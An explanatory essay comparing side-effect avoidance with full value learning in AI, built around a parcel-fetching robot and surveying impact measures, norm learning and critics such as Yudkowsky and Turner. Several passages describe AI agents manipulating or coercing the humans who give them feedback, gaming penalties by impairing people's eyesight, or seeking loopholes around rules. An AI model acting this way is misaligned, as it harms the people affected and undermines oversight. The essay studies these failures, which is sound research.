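# Whether learning which side effects matter is easier than learning human values

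## What exactly is being compared?

The side-effect problem in artificial intelligence is how to get a machine to carry out a task without damaging things that nobody thought to mention. One proposal is to have the machine learn from people which changes they object to, without trying to learn everything they value. Sceptics answer that the machine would need to know most of what people value to tell which changes matter. Who is right depends on what the machine would have to learn and on what "easier" means.

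The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each moment the agent's surroundings are in some state. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and a formula called the reward returns a number. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour with a high total reward. A state consists of features, which are properties of the world that can change, such as whether a lamp is on. Ideally the reward would match what the designer wants, but designers rarely manage to write that down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore distinguishes the true reward, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and is never seen by the agent, from the proxy reward, the approximation that the agent maximises.

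### A robot fetches a parcel

For example, a household robot might have to bring a parcel from the doorstep to the kitchen table. The home has three other features: the vase is intact or broken, the rug is clean or dirty, and the front door is closed or open. The home can therefore end up in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. When the robot sets out, the vase is intact, the rug is clean and the door is closed.

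Suppose the proxy reward is 10 points for delivering the parcel, minus 1 point for every ten seconds. On the fastest trip, which takes 40 seconds, the robot rolls over the rug with wet wheels, clips the vase, leaves the door open and earns 6 points. Driving round the rug adds 10 seconds, slowing down beside the vase adds another 10, and closing the door adds 5, so the careful trip takes 65 seconds and earns 3.5 points. The reward doesn't favour breaking the vase, but it has no penalty for it either, so a robot maximising the reward would break the vase to save even a second.

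*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), gave the problem its familiar form with a similar example, in which a robot moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water. They argued that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could still damage the electrical sockets or the walls. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), connects this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI of stating everything that an action does not change. A reward has to cover both what to do and what to leave alone, and there is no natural end to the list of things to leave alone.

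Indifference can do more harm than the word suggests. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where several attributes that a person cares about compete for limited resources, and a robot's proxy mentions only some of them. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one and score higher, so the state would not be final. The result depends on scarcity. The vase is at risk because protecting it takes time, which the proxy counts.

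Their model also provides a simple argument for side-effect avoidance. If the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy values the mentioned ones correctly, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in what the person wants. But the attributes in the model are by definition the things the person cares about, so the robot needs a list of the omitted ones to hold them fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say plainly that this is a difficult requirement.

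Amodei and colleagues had already suggested one way to get it. They observed that side effects look more alike from task to task than goals do. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A designer could train the penalty for side effects over many tasks, keep it separate from the part of the agent that represents the task, and reuse it elsewhere. They expected side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of the world may already reflect human preferences. But they added that an agent need not avoid a side effect everyone likes, only harm to other people's interests, which is a step towards the sceptics' objection.

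Ordinary products have had this problem too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) cites a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The paper uses "negative side effects" only for undesired ones. Here, "side effect" means any change an agent causes that its stated goal neither requires nor rules out, whether welcome or not, because the dispute is about sorting the unwelcome ones from the rest.

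*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) raises the same worry about language-model agents, which act through software tools. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gives figures for a setting where such agents can do each other coding favours at the expense of an absent team. On trap requests, 43.9% of the favours did harm. An explicit penalty for that harm reduced this to 24.1%, though the agents also granted fewer favours overall (70.5% against 77.5%). An automatic report identifying the code behind any broken tests worked better, reducing the harmful share to 20.7% and raising the favour rate to 87%. So part of the problem was that the agents did not know what their edits had broken. But the tests already marked which changes mattered, and a living room has no such tests.

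### Three routes

Two of the routes keep the proxy reward and subtract something from it:

score = proxy reward − weight × penalty

A value-agnostic impact measure computes the penalty without using information about what people want. The crudest version counts the features that differ from a baseline, which here is the state in which the robot found the home. With a penalty of 2 points per changed feature, the fast trip falls from 6 points to 0 and the careful trip stays at 3.5, so the robot takes the careful trip and the vase survives. Researchers have built much subtler measures. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, reward the agent for remaining able to perform possible future tasks.

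An agent can instead learn the side-effect penalty from people. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe an agent that sorts features into free ones, which it may change, locked ones, which it must not, and unknown ones, which it treats as locked until the user tells it otherwise. In effect, a forbidden change has infinite weight. Suppose the owner of the parcel robot locks the vase and the rug and frees the door. The robot now skips closing the door, takes 60 seconds and earns 4 points. It has learned which of the three features it may change, but not whether the vase matters more than the rug.

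Full value learning replaces the proxy with a learned goal good enough to pursue without limit. Such a goal must rank all eight states and much else. The table compares the three for an owner who slightly prefers the door open on a warm day. The numbers are invented for the example, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| End state | Features changed | Changes the owner objects to | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
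| Vase intact, rug clean, door closed | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Vase intact, rug clean, door open | 1 | 0 | 95 |
| Vase intact, rug dirty, door closed | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Vase intact, rug dirty, door open | 2 | 1 | 75 |
| Vase broken, rug clean, door closed | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Vase broken, rug clean, door open | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| Vase broken, rug dirty, door closed | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Vase broken, rug dirty, door open | 3 | 2 | 5 |

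Counting features rates an open door the same as a broken vase, although they are 75 points apart. The owner's objections distinguish those two but rate a broken vase the same as a dirty rug, which is 50 points better. Only the last column would lead a robot to open the door when it has no parcel to fetch, and a robot given that column as its goal has no reason to limit itself to opening doors. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) divides existing methods in roughly the same way, into redesigning the reward, constraining the agent's actions and minimising deviations from a baseline.

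The middle route and full value learning are less distinct than they appear in the table. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a permission may depend on other features. For example, a user might accept open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay closed. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent leaves the house door open and the wind knocks over a vase indoors. For the parcel robot, "the door is free" then becomes "the door is free unless it is windy and the vase is standing in the draught". With each such condition, the list of objections includes a little more of what full value learning would have to learn.

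Full value learning is also called ambitious value learning, to distinguish it from narrow value learning. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano describes the ambitious kind as an AI learning a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. The AI might choose radically different intermediate steps from the ones the person would have chosen. In the narrow kind, the AI learns the subgoals and instrumental values that the person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment into the diary. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines the ambitious kind as learning an explicit utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) from human behaviour, so that a system maximising it can do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah uses "narrow" a little more loosely than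 Christiano, for any method that produces the desired behaviour within some domain, including plain imitation.

Side-effect knowledge looks narrow, since the owner's three answers concern only this home and its objects and give the robot no goal to pursue. But the claim under examination is that this knowledge is easier to learn than human values in the ambitious sense. The difference in difficulty would be much smaller if the comparison were with narrow value learning, because a robot that has learned how its owner likes parcels fetched has probably also learned something about the rug. And a penalty meant for reuse in every task, as Amodei and colleagues proposed, has to cover far more than one home.

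### What "easier" could mean

Someone who says that learning which side effects matter is easier than learning human values may mean that it takes less information in principle, that it takes fewer human answers or demonstrations, that more error is acceptable, or that the agent has less chance to manipulate what it learns.

Information is the easiest to quantify. Three independent yes or no answers are 3 bits. If permissions depend on one another, the robot may need a separate verdict on each of the eight end states, which is 8 bits. A strict ranking of those states is one of 40,320 possible orders, or a little over 15 bits. (An owner whose values add up, as in the table, can be described in fewer.) Marklund and colleagues apply the same measure to goals in general, and prove a lower bound on how many bits about the true reward a proxy must carry if a very capable agent is to maximise the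 proxy safely. Roughly, the bound multiplies the bits needed to identify one safe outcome by the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to list before one proved attainable. For a coding agent, they put the first at perhaps terabytes and the second at perhaps millions or billions. The proof assumes that the reward of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the rewards of others, but human preferences have much more pattern than that. A companion theorem is more useful here. It shows that, under a mild condition and with enough restraint on the agent's capabilities, some proxy beats uninformed behaviour however few bits it carries. The information a goal needs therefore depends on how hard the agent will optimise it, which is one good reason to think a cautious robot could manage with less.

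Counting bits is different from counting human answers. Zhang and colleagues' agent never asks about a box or a door that no optimal plan would disturb, so it can leave much of the home unlearned. In their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the goal is to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists. A single bit can also require many answers because, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out, human feedback is expensive and may arrive late or biased. Measured by the number of answers, the feature-counting penalty is the easiest of all because it needs none, though someone had to choose the three features.

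Tolerance of error can favour a different route from either of these. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite world in which training guarantees only that the agent's values agree with people's on all but a certain fraction of states. If people rate no state as perfect, a guarantee that allows even one wrong state also allows a catastrophic goal, meaning one that drives human value to its minimum as the agent's power grows. In the paper's example, an agent at a railway junction values three of the four switch settings correctly but gives the top score to the fourth, which causes a collision. In the parcel home, one wrong entry in eight would be enough. If the owner had rated both undamaged states as perfect, three entries would have to be wrong. The theorem shows that a catastrophic goal is possible under such a guarantee,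 but not how often one will occur.

A mistaken permission usually does less harm. If the robot wrongly treats the door as locked, it wastes five seconds. If it wrongly treats the vase as free to break, the owner may lose a vase, but the robot will break it only when doing so saves time. That limit offers little protection in a world as tightly constrained as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, where nearly every side effect saves something.

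Manipulation becomes a concern whenever a robot learns from people. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with a human in its reward loop may have an incentive to coerce or harm that human. A household robot might do something milder, such as asking about the rug while its owner is rushing to catch a train, to get a yes. A penalty computed without human input gives the robot no answer to influence. Amodei and colleagues also suggested training a reward in advance and then freezing it, which prevents the same manipulation when the reward is learned from people, but the robot then learns nothing afterwards. An owner who later buys a second vase would have no way to tell the robot about it.

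## Why might learning what to avoid take less?

Rohin Shah splits learning values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He expects ordinary AI research to keep making progress on the first. He argues that the second needs new work, because catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know what not to do. The system doesn't have to get everything right, because people can keep building better systems as long as none of them makes a mistake bad enough to end the process.

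Much of what people should avoid doing is covered by norms, the shared and mostly unwritten rules of a society. Children learn not to litter and not to take other people's things. Someone who hires a cleaner expects them not to break the vases, even if nobody mentions it. Shah is optimistic mainly because people demonstrably learn norms. Values are hard to define, and people don't know their own very well, if they have settled values at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites many critics, including Shah, who have questioned treating human preferences as a function for a machine to maximise. There are also plenty of everyday examples of norms, so researchers can already check whether a machine follows them.

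*Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes how people might learn a prohibition from very little evidence. A learner who hears "Don't dax!", where daxing is some unfamiliar act, can't tell whether this is advice, like a warning about rattlesnakes, or a rule, like the ban on hitting one's brother. The paper proposes that learners lean towards hearing a rule, and may then pass it on to others as one. This bias makes learning quick but also produces some rules that nobody intended. For a robot that only has to avoid damage, an unnecessary rule usually just wastes a little time.

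Language models also provide evidence that machines can learn norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings by 555 Americans of how appropriate various acts are in various places, such as crying on a bus or reading in church. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models beat between 96% and 98.7% of the participants. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they had to estimate an average while the people gave their own opinions. GPT-4.5 also made some odd mistakes, such as scoring waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0 out of 9 when people gave it 7.7. More importantly, these models had learned from a vast amount of human writing, which also contains a lot of information about what people value. The result supports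 Shah's claim that norms are learnable, but it doesn't show that learning them takes less data than learning values.

Shah limits the claim in several ways. It compares norms only with ambitious value learning, not with alternatives such as corrigibility, which means building a system that accepts correction and shutdown. A norm-following system also couldn't be left to run the future. Humans would stay in charge and use it as a tool, and if they wanted a system to pursue their values unsupervised, they would still have to work out what those values are. Norms also fit poorly with current AI methods, which mostly maximise a score, because many different behaviours can obey all the norms and none of them is best by that standard.

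### Changing norms and near misses

Norms differ between groups and change over time, as Shah accepts. Powerful AI could make norms harder to learn by changing technology so fast that they have to change quickly too. Hadfield (2025) argues in *Alignment is social* that this is a reason to build systems that can follow a society's norms as they shift, which a fixed document such as a constitution can't do by itself.

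Another objection is that a capable system with a goal will look for the nearest strategy that no rule blocks. A parcel robot that is forbidden to touch the vase might shove the table it stands on. Shah thinks this is very likely if the norms are fixed in advance, but that it may be manageable if they keep changing as fast as the world does, and adds that it is too early to say. This reply is fairly weak, because people usually notice a near miss after it has happened. Updating the norms can then protect the next vase, but it can't prevent damage that leaves people unable to make further corrections. A system could also follow a norm with far more skill than people have. People are generally allowed to say whatever others find interesting, but a machine might use the same freedom to write something so gripping that it overrides the listener's judgement. Shah treats this as another case of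 technology changing faster than norms.

There is also reason to doubt that norms take less learning than values. Drivers may not care which side of the road they use, but a self-driving car has to drive on the side they have settled on, and no amount of information about each driver's values would reveal which side that is. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) also describes "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. For example, men among the Awá people of Brazil use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, and the villagers mock the one man who uses bright feathers. A machine that worked out what arrows are for would probably drop both practices and so break the group's rules. In the paper's simulations, groups with many silly rules that took little effort to follow held together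 better, which suggests that such rules are common. A learner can't derive them from a smaller set of values and may have to learn them one at a time.

### Some preferences, but not all

Stuart Armstrong's argument relies on agreement between people rather than on norms. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* starts with an AI that has four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a coloured light and the fourth starts a nuclear war. Anyone would call the war the high-impact choice. But if a formula for low impact has to work for every conceivable goal, it has to cover a goal for which a yellow light is an unthinkable disaster, and by that standard the war is the cautious option. To dismiss such a goal as stupid, the designer needs some information on what people care about. The same applies to physical changes. Breaking a vase and disturbing the convection currents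 in a room are both irreversible, and an agent has to know that only the vase matters.

So defining low impact requires some knowledge of human preferences, but Armstrong argues that it doesn't require all of them and is "strictly easier" than writing down a goal that captures human values. People disagree enormously about morality, but people of all political and cultural persuasions would tell a robot to spare the vases and ignore the convection currents. An agent can therefore learn what counts as low impact without learning its owner's moral outlook.

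This is true, since the verdict on the vase follows from the owner's values but isn't enough to work out all of them. However, agreement only shows that the agent can skip whatever people disagree about, and what remains could still be large. Two people who argue about taxes may both dislike pain, spoiled food, lost photographs and many other things, and an agent that had learned everything they share would have learned most of what either of them values. Agreement is also strongest in easy cases like the vase, whereas an Awá villager and a visitor from London might disagree about whether a robot had damaged an arrow by letting it go cold.

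After many failed attempts at defining low impact, Armstrong suspects that identifying what matters is much harder than finding the right formula to put it into. Shah questioned this reasoning because Armstrong's examples consider every possible goal, and researchers often get decent results on problems that are provably unsolvable in that general form. Shah also argued that a system that forms sensible concepts would probably not regard a yellow light as a disaster. Armstrong answered that somebody still has to say, at least partly, what makes a goal reasonable. Shah thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, though not confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a billion. If Shah is right about how systems form concepts, people may have to supply much less of the information about what matters.

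Victoria Krakovna thinks an impact measure can depend on human values, as long as it needs less input about human preferences than general value learning does. Armstrong fully agreed with this criterion in a discussion of whether a robot may kick over a bucket of water. One method that Krakovna thinks plausibly meets it infers what people want to preserve from the state of the world when the agent arrives. If a vase is still standing in a busy home, the residents have presumably been stepping round it. The agent doesn't have to ask them, although they did supply the information by being careful. Krakovna also suggests choosing auxiliary rewards (extra goals used to test whether an action changes what the agent could achieve) that sample the things people care about, and leaving the rest to generalisation. Choosing them may not be easy, but Krakovna doubts that it is as hard as learning values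 in general.

A theoretical argument for learning less comes from Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, who studies how many messages humans and AI systems must exchange before they roughly agree on a set of objectives. For one human and one AI system, the number of messages that is enough grows, up to constant factors, as

M × D + M³ / (ε² × δ²)

where M is the number of objectives, D is the number of states in the largest task, ε is the disagreement allowed and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Halving the number of objectives halves the first term and divides the second by eight. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Nayebi therefore recommends settling on a small set of values and proposes five, in strict order of priority: deference to humans, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and a bounded task reward. But a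 smaller M does nothing about D, which doubles with every yes-or-no feature added to the world. Nayebi also fills the low-impact entry with an impact measure, so the argument favours having few objectives without showing how hard it is to learn which side effects matter.

### Ten answers or 8,769 bits

One way to apply Krakovna's criterion is to count bits. In the parcel home, the permissions took 3 bits and a strict ranking took about 15.3. With ten such features, there are 1,024 end states. The robot then needs 10 bits to learn what to avoid, one for each answer to "may this change?", but a strict ranking takes about 8,769 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,024 factorial). On these figures, the ranking takes nearly 900 times as much information.

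Most of that gap arises because only the side-effect learner gets to assume that each feature matters separately, so that the owner's view of the vase doesn't depend on the state of the rug. Ten answers are enough only if that assumption holds, while the ranking allows for every possible kind of dependence. The value learner needs far less if it can make the same assumption. In the parcel home, opening the door adds 5 points, dirtying the rug takes away 20 and breaking the vase takes away 70. Starting from 90 points for the undisturbed home, those three weights give the value of all eight end states. Only 96 of the 40,320 possible rankings can arise from adding up weights like this, so specifying the ranking takes about 6.6 bits instead of 15.3.

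With ten features, the value learner and the side-effect learner each need ten answers from the owner. The value learner needs a weight for each feature. If the weights are whole numbers between −100 and 100, the ten answers carry at most 77 bits. The side-effect learner needs only a sign for each feature, meaning whether the change is bad, so its ten answers carry at most 10 bits, about an eighth as much. Signs are probably also easier to give, since most people would find it simpler to forbid breaking a vase than to assign the breakage a number.

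### Where the saving breaks down

The ten signs are not enough when features matter in combination. Suppose the owner has two spare keys and wouldn't mind losing either one, but would mind losing both. If the robot asks about each key separately, the owner says it may lose that key, and the robot concludes that it may lose both. Treating unknown features as locked doesn't help, because the robot counts both keys as known. To be sure, it would have to ask about combinations of changes, and ten features have 1,023 of those.

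*The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) shows how the number of questions a learner may need grows. Such a network records which value of each feature a person prefers, and that preference can depend on other features as long as the dependencies don't form a circle. The network doesn't record how strong the preferences are, so it is much like a list of permissions with conditions attached. The paper measures complexity by the VC dimension, which here is the largest number of comparisons whose answers could come out in every possible combination. None of those answers helps predict the others, so a learner that asks only yes-or-no questions may need at least that many. The paper's formulas give the following figures for ten yes-or-no features.

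| Other features that each preference may depend on | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Up to 1 | at least 19 |
| Up to 2 | at least 35 |
| Up to 3 | at least 63 |
| Up to 9 | 1,023 |

Learning what to avoid can still take less if permissions depend on one another a little, but not if that dependence is unlimited. Zhang and colleagues, whose agent asks which features it may change, assume for most of their paper that permissions are independent. Without that assumption, they note, the agent's planning may have to cover as many cases as there are states. They suggest some shortcuts. If the agent knows that all boxes have the same status, it needs to ask about only one. It can also treat a door as something it must close again, even if the owner would sometimes let it stay open. Cautious shortcuts like these make the agent somewhat less efficient but don't permit anything the owner has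 forbidden.

Unavoidable side effects cause a different problem. Suppose the robot can reach the kitchen only by dirtying the rug or breaking the vase, and the owner has forbidden both. The robot then has no permitted way to deliver the parcel. Stopping is fine if the parcel contains socks, but perhaps not if it contains urgent medicine. One reply to Shah raised the case of a robot that can't rescue someone from a burning flat because a norm forbids entering a home uninvited. Stopping can also cause harm directly, for example if the robot blocks a doorway.

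For urgent tasks such as firefighting, Krakovna suggests lowering the weight on the whole side-effect penalty. That lets the robot act, but to choose dirtying a rug over breaking a vase, it must also know that the broken vase is worse. Ranking ten harms by seriousness takes nearly 22 bits, and deciding whether two small harms are worse than one large one requires knowing roughly how much weight each harm has. The more often a robot faces such choices, the less it saves by learning only the signs of the weights.

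### Learning the norms before the task

An agent can also learn norms from demonstrations first and the task afterwards. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tested this in a simulated supermarket. Their agent first watches others. If everyone who reached a given state took the same action there, the agent must take it too, and if they took different actions, it may take any of those but no others. It then learns the task by trial and error, using only the allowed actions.

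In one test, the agent had to walk to the shopping baskets from anywhere in a shop of 437 grid squares. From 1,000 demonstrations, it learned a single obligatory action for each of 278 squares, out of the 349 that mattered, which left only a fifth to explore. It reached the baskets almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 practice runs to do well. On the full shopping task, an ordinary learner could break norms more than 50 times in a single early run, while the constrained agent broke none. Scheutz and Little also tried reward inference, which works out a demonstrator's goal from behaviour. It took about 50 hours on the basket task. It recovered the reward for reaching the baskets and the penalty for each step, but nothing they could use as a norm.

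The speed is impressive, but the perfect record follows largely from the set-up. The demonstrators never broke a norm and every action had its expected result, so an agent that copied their choices couldn't break one either. In the basket test, the demonstrator was a program trained with a penalty for breaking norms, so somebody had already written those norms down. Many of the 278 obligations are probably not norms. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that "Go north from this square" may just be the quickest way to the baskets. In such cases the agent has learned what to do, which Shah separates from learning what to avoid.

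A second procedure comes closer to general rules. It compares two shopping trips, finds the places both shoppers visited, and records what changed between one shared place and the next. From two trips with different shopping lists, it derived the rules that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Unlike the square-by-square rules, these would make sense in another supermarket.

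*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) criticises the approach for assuming that no demonstrator misbehaves and for mistaking merely convenient actions for norms. These "false positive" norms obscure the real ones. A household robot might notice that its owner always passes the sofa on the left and treat passing on the right as forbidden. If a guest's suitcase then blocked the left side, the robot would be stuck, even though nobody had ever objected to passing on the right.

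## Does judging which changes matter already require most of human values?

Sceptics think that an agent that knew enough to avoid harmful side effects reliably would already have learned most of human values. They think the hard part is learning what people care about, which an agent can miss even when it notices what they do. For example, a robot that always passes the sofa on the left because its owner does hasn't learned that the owner doesn't care which side anyone takes. The sceptics have good arguments that avoiding harmful side effects reliably takes a lot of information about values, but their arguments that it takes nearly all of it are weaker and depend on how the penalty for side effects works.

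### Pink cars

The best-known version of the objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Arbital's *Low impact*, he describes the universe as a long list of variables. An agent should leave alone any variable whose change would make things worse for people, but somebody has to determine which variables those are, and he calls that question value-laden. A companion entry, *value laden*, applies the term to any category that an agent couldn't reliably identify without a lot of complicated information about what people want.

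Suppose a cancer drug raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%. That probably isn't very important. If the drug raises serotonin by 5% and the patient's mood changes significantly, most people would think that quite important. A machine could predict both changes perfectly and still have no way to tell that people mind only the change in serotonin.

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI told to paint all cars pink with as few side effects as possible. People will notice that their cars are pink, which is a further effect. If the AI is penalized for every further effect, it has a reason to stop people noticing, perhaps by interfering with their eyesight. The designer might therefore exempt anything that follows from the cars being pink. But the AI could use paint made of microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the job is done and eat bystanders, which also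 follows from the cars having been painted. People accept the first effect and are horrified by the second, and it is hard to find any other difference that a formula could use. Yudkowsky argues that if the design has to detect directly which effects people find acceptable, it has lost the simplicity that made "low impact" more attractive than "low badness".

The designer could exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing a task share. Most ways of painting a car pink lead to people noticing, and very few lead to self-copying paint. Yudkowsky doubts that this rule works in general. An AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant should try to release no radioactivity at all, however much a typical shutdown releases. The size of an effect isn't a reliable guide either. A cure for cancer would cut hospitals' income and raise the world's population, and hardly anyone would want an AI to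 prevent those effects.

The example makes it hard to believe that physics alone could sort acceptable effects from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't show that sorting them takes a great deal of information. The owner of a pink car could permit people to notice it and forbid all other effects. Yudkowsky suggests something similar as a fallback, since an ordinary task may have only a limited number of further effects worth permitting. A good measure could also list a plan's largest effects for human operators to judge.

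A cautious agent can get by with less knowledge too. A category that contains everything people care about, plus a lot that they don't, may be much simpler to describe than the exact category. *value laden* compares this to a library containing every possible book, which holds less information than a library containing just one. In the parcel home, the rule "avoid every change" protects the vase and the rug without any answers from the owner, and its only mistake is that it also forbids opening the door.

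For this reason, Yudkowsky hoped for a general measure of impact and distrusted lists of bad effects. An AI that gained the ability to affect something new could do harm that nobody had thought to list. Learned categories have a similar weakness. Suppose programmers train an AI to recognise persons and avoid harming them, but their examples don't include a brain frozen in the hope of later revival. By many natural measures, that brain is more like a rock than a person, so the AI may classify it as something it can damage. The case for protecting the brain rests on a moral argument that the AI didn't need in order to classify the training examples.

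In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment", meaning that an agent may fail to do exactly what people want but can at least avoid catastrophes. But Krakovna was not certain that building preferences into an impact measure would be easier than learning values in general.

### How much is there to know?

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) argues that judging which changes matter requires an enormous amount of information about human values. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. In the essay's example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You point the device at a photograph of her and ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you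 try again and forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device also avoids outcomes in which you press a regret button, but a burning beam kills you before you can reach it.

You could keep adding conditions, such as that she is unburned as well as alive, and preferably not traumatised by a giant purple monster carrying her out. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die in saving her, though better if it lived. Yudkowsky then asks whether it would be acceptable for a convicted murderer to die, or for every copy of a Bach fugue to be lost. And what if she has only eighteen months to live anyway? He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

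These examples fall into two groups, and only the first is about side effects in the ordinary sense. The explosion and the fall satisfy the early conditions, which forbid only particular causes of death. A plain objection to the mother being dead would have ruled out both. Burns and trauma add to a long list of objections, but a person could answer each item with a yes or a no. The dog, the murderer and the fugue are different because the owner of the device objects to losing any of them but still has to decide what the mother's life is worth, and a list of objections doesn't include that decision.

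The Outcome Pump is also an extreme case of a dangerous optimiser, because it searches every physically possible future and gives ordinary ones no extra weight. Neither a human rescuer nor a robot that can only carry people down stairs needs to be told to leave the gas main alone. Marklund and colleagues' result that a weaker agent can manage with a less informative goal applies here. Yudkowsky's conclusion is most plausible for an agent whose options no human could survey.

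In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky said the story was about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much somebody has to build into a machine's goals. He objected to readers who took it as a prediction that a superintelligent machine couldn't understand those values. A language model that predicts social norms well doesn't refute his point, although it may make the information much easier to supply.

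Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI alignment, similarly suspected that impact measures might work in toy models but would be hard or impossible to get working in the real world, because what counts as a harmful side effect there is too complex to capture easily. Suppose a company tells an AI to make money. It wants the AI to invent and sell useful gadgets, but not to hack a bank, run a Ponzi scheme or sell gadgets that catch fire. All of these plans have large effects on other people, and a rule that separates the acceptable plan from the others would have to include much of what people think about fairness, property and danger.

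Dai offered this as an intuition and didn't estimate how complex the rule would be. Dai also recognised that a measure might aim only to prevent catastrophes, which is a lower standard. In the parcel home, an owner who regards only a broken vase as a catastrophe could tell the robot everything it needs to know in one answer, but the robot would still dirty rugs. Dai objected that an AI made safe only against catastrophes wouldn't be safe to use for ordinary goals, because it could still do plenty of lesser harm.

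### A penalty that would also be a goal

Alex Turner, a researcher who has designed impact measures, made a stronger claim in 2018. Turner wrote that a robust impact measure that took account of human values would be "value-alignment complete", meaning that anyone who built one would also have solved the problem of giving an AI the right values. An agent that only minimized such a measure would already be aligned. If Turner is right, building such a measure is no easier than solving that problem.

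Turner gave the reason in a single sentence, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. Let V be the value of a state to the person concerned, and let the penalty be the amount of value lost relative to a baseline:

penalty = V(baseline) − V(state)

The agent can't change V(baseline), so it can lower the penalty only by raising V(state). An agent that minimises the penalty therefore maximises V, which is what full value learning was supposed to achieve.

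The parcel home shows where the argument can fail. The table lists its eight end states from best to worst, with the starting state as the baseline. The two-way penalty is the one above, and the loss-only penalty is the same except that it never falls below zero.

| End state | Value to the owner | Two-way penalty | Loss-only penalty | Worse than the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, rug clean, door open | 95 | −5 | 0 | No |
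| Vase intact, rug clean, door closed (start) | 90 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Vase intact, rug dirty, door open | 75 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Vase intact, rug dirty, door closed | 70 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Vase broken, rug clean, door open | 25 | 65 | 65 | Yes |
| Vase broken, rug clean, door closed | 20 | 70 | 70 | Yes |
| Vase broken, rug dirty, door open | 5 | 85 | 85 | Yes |
| Vase broken, rug dirty, door closed | 0 | 90 | 90 | Yes |

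A robot that minimises the two-way penalty opens the door, because that penalty rewards improvements by going below zero. A robot that minimises the loss-only penalty has no reason to open it, because standing in the hall all day scores just as well. The argument depends on Turner's condition that the measure should indicate which way is "good", because a penalty that counts only losses gives no direction among states that are at least as good as the baseline.

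Loss-only penalties are also a standard way of defining harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm an action does to someone by comparing that person's utility with what it would have been under a default action:

harm = max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}

They average this over what might have happened under the default, and define benefit the same way with the two utilities swapped. They prove that the expected gain in utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The two-way penalty is therefore harm minus benefit, and Turner's argument works only if the penalty includes the benefit. Richens and colleagues apply their definition to doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with no dose as the default. An agent that only minimised harm would never prescribe the drug, and few patients would consider such an agent aligned.

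*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a similar measure of harm that can't fall below zero. It also simplifies utility to two levels, so a person is either well off or not. This removes the need to know how much worse one bad outcome is than another.

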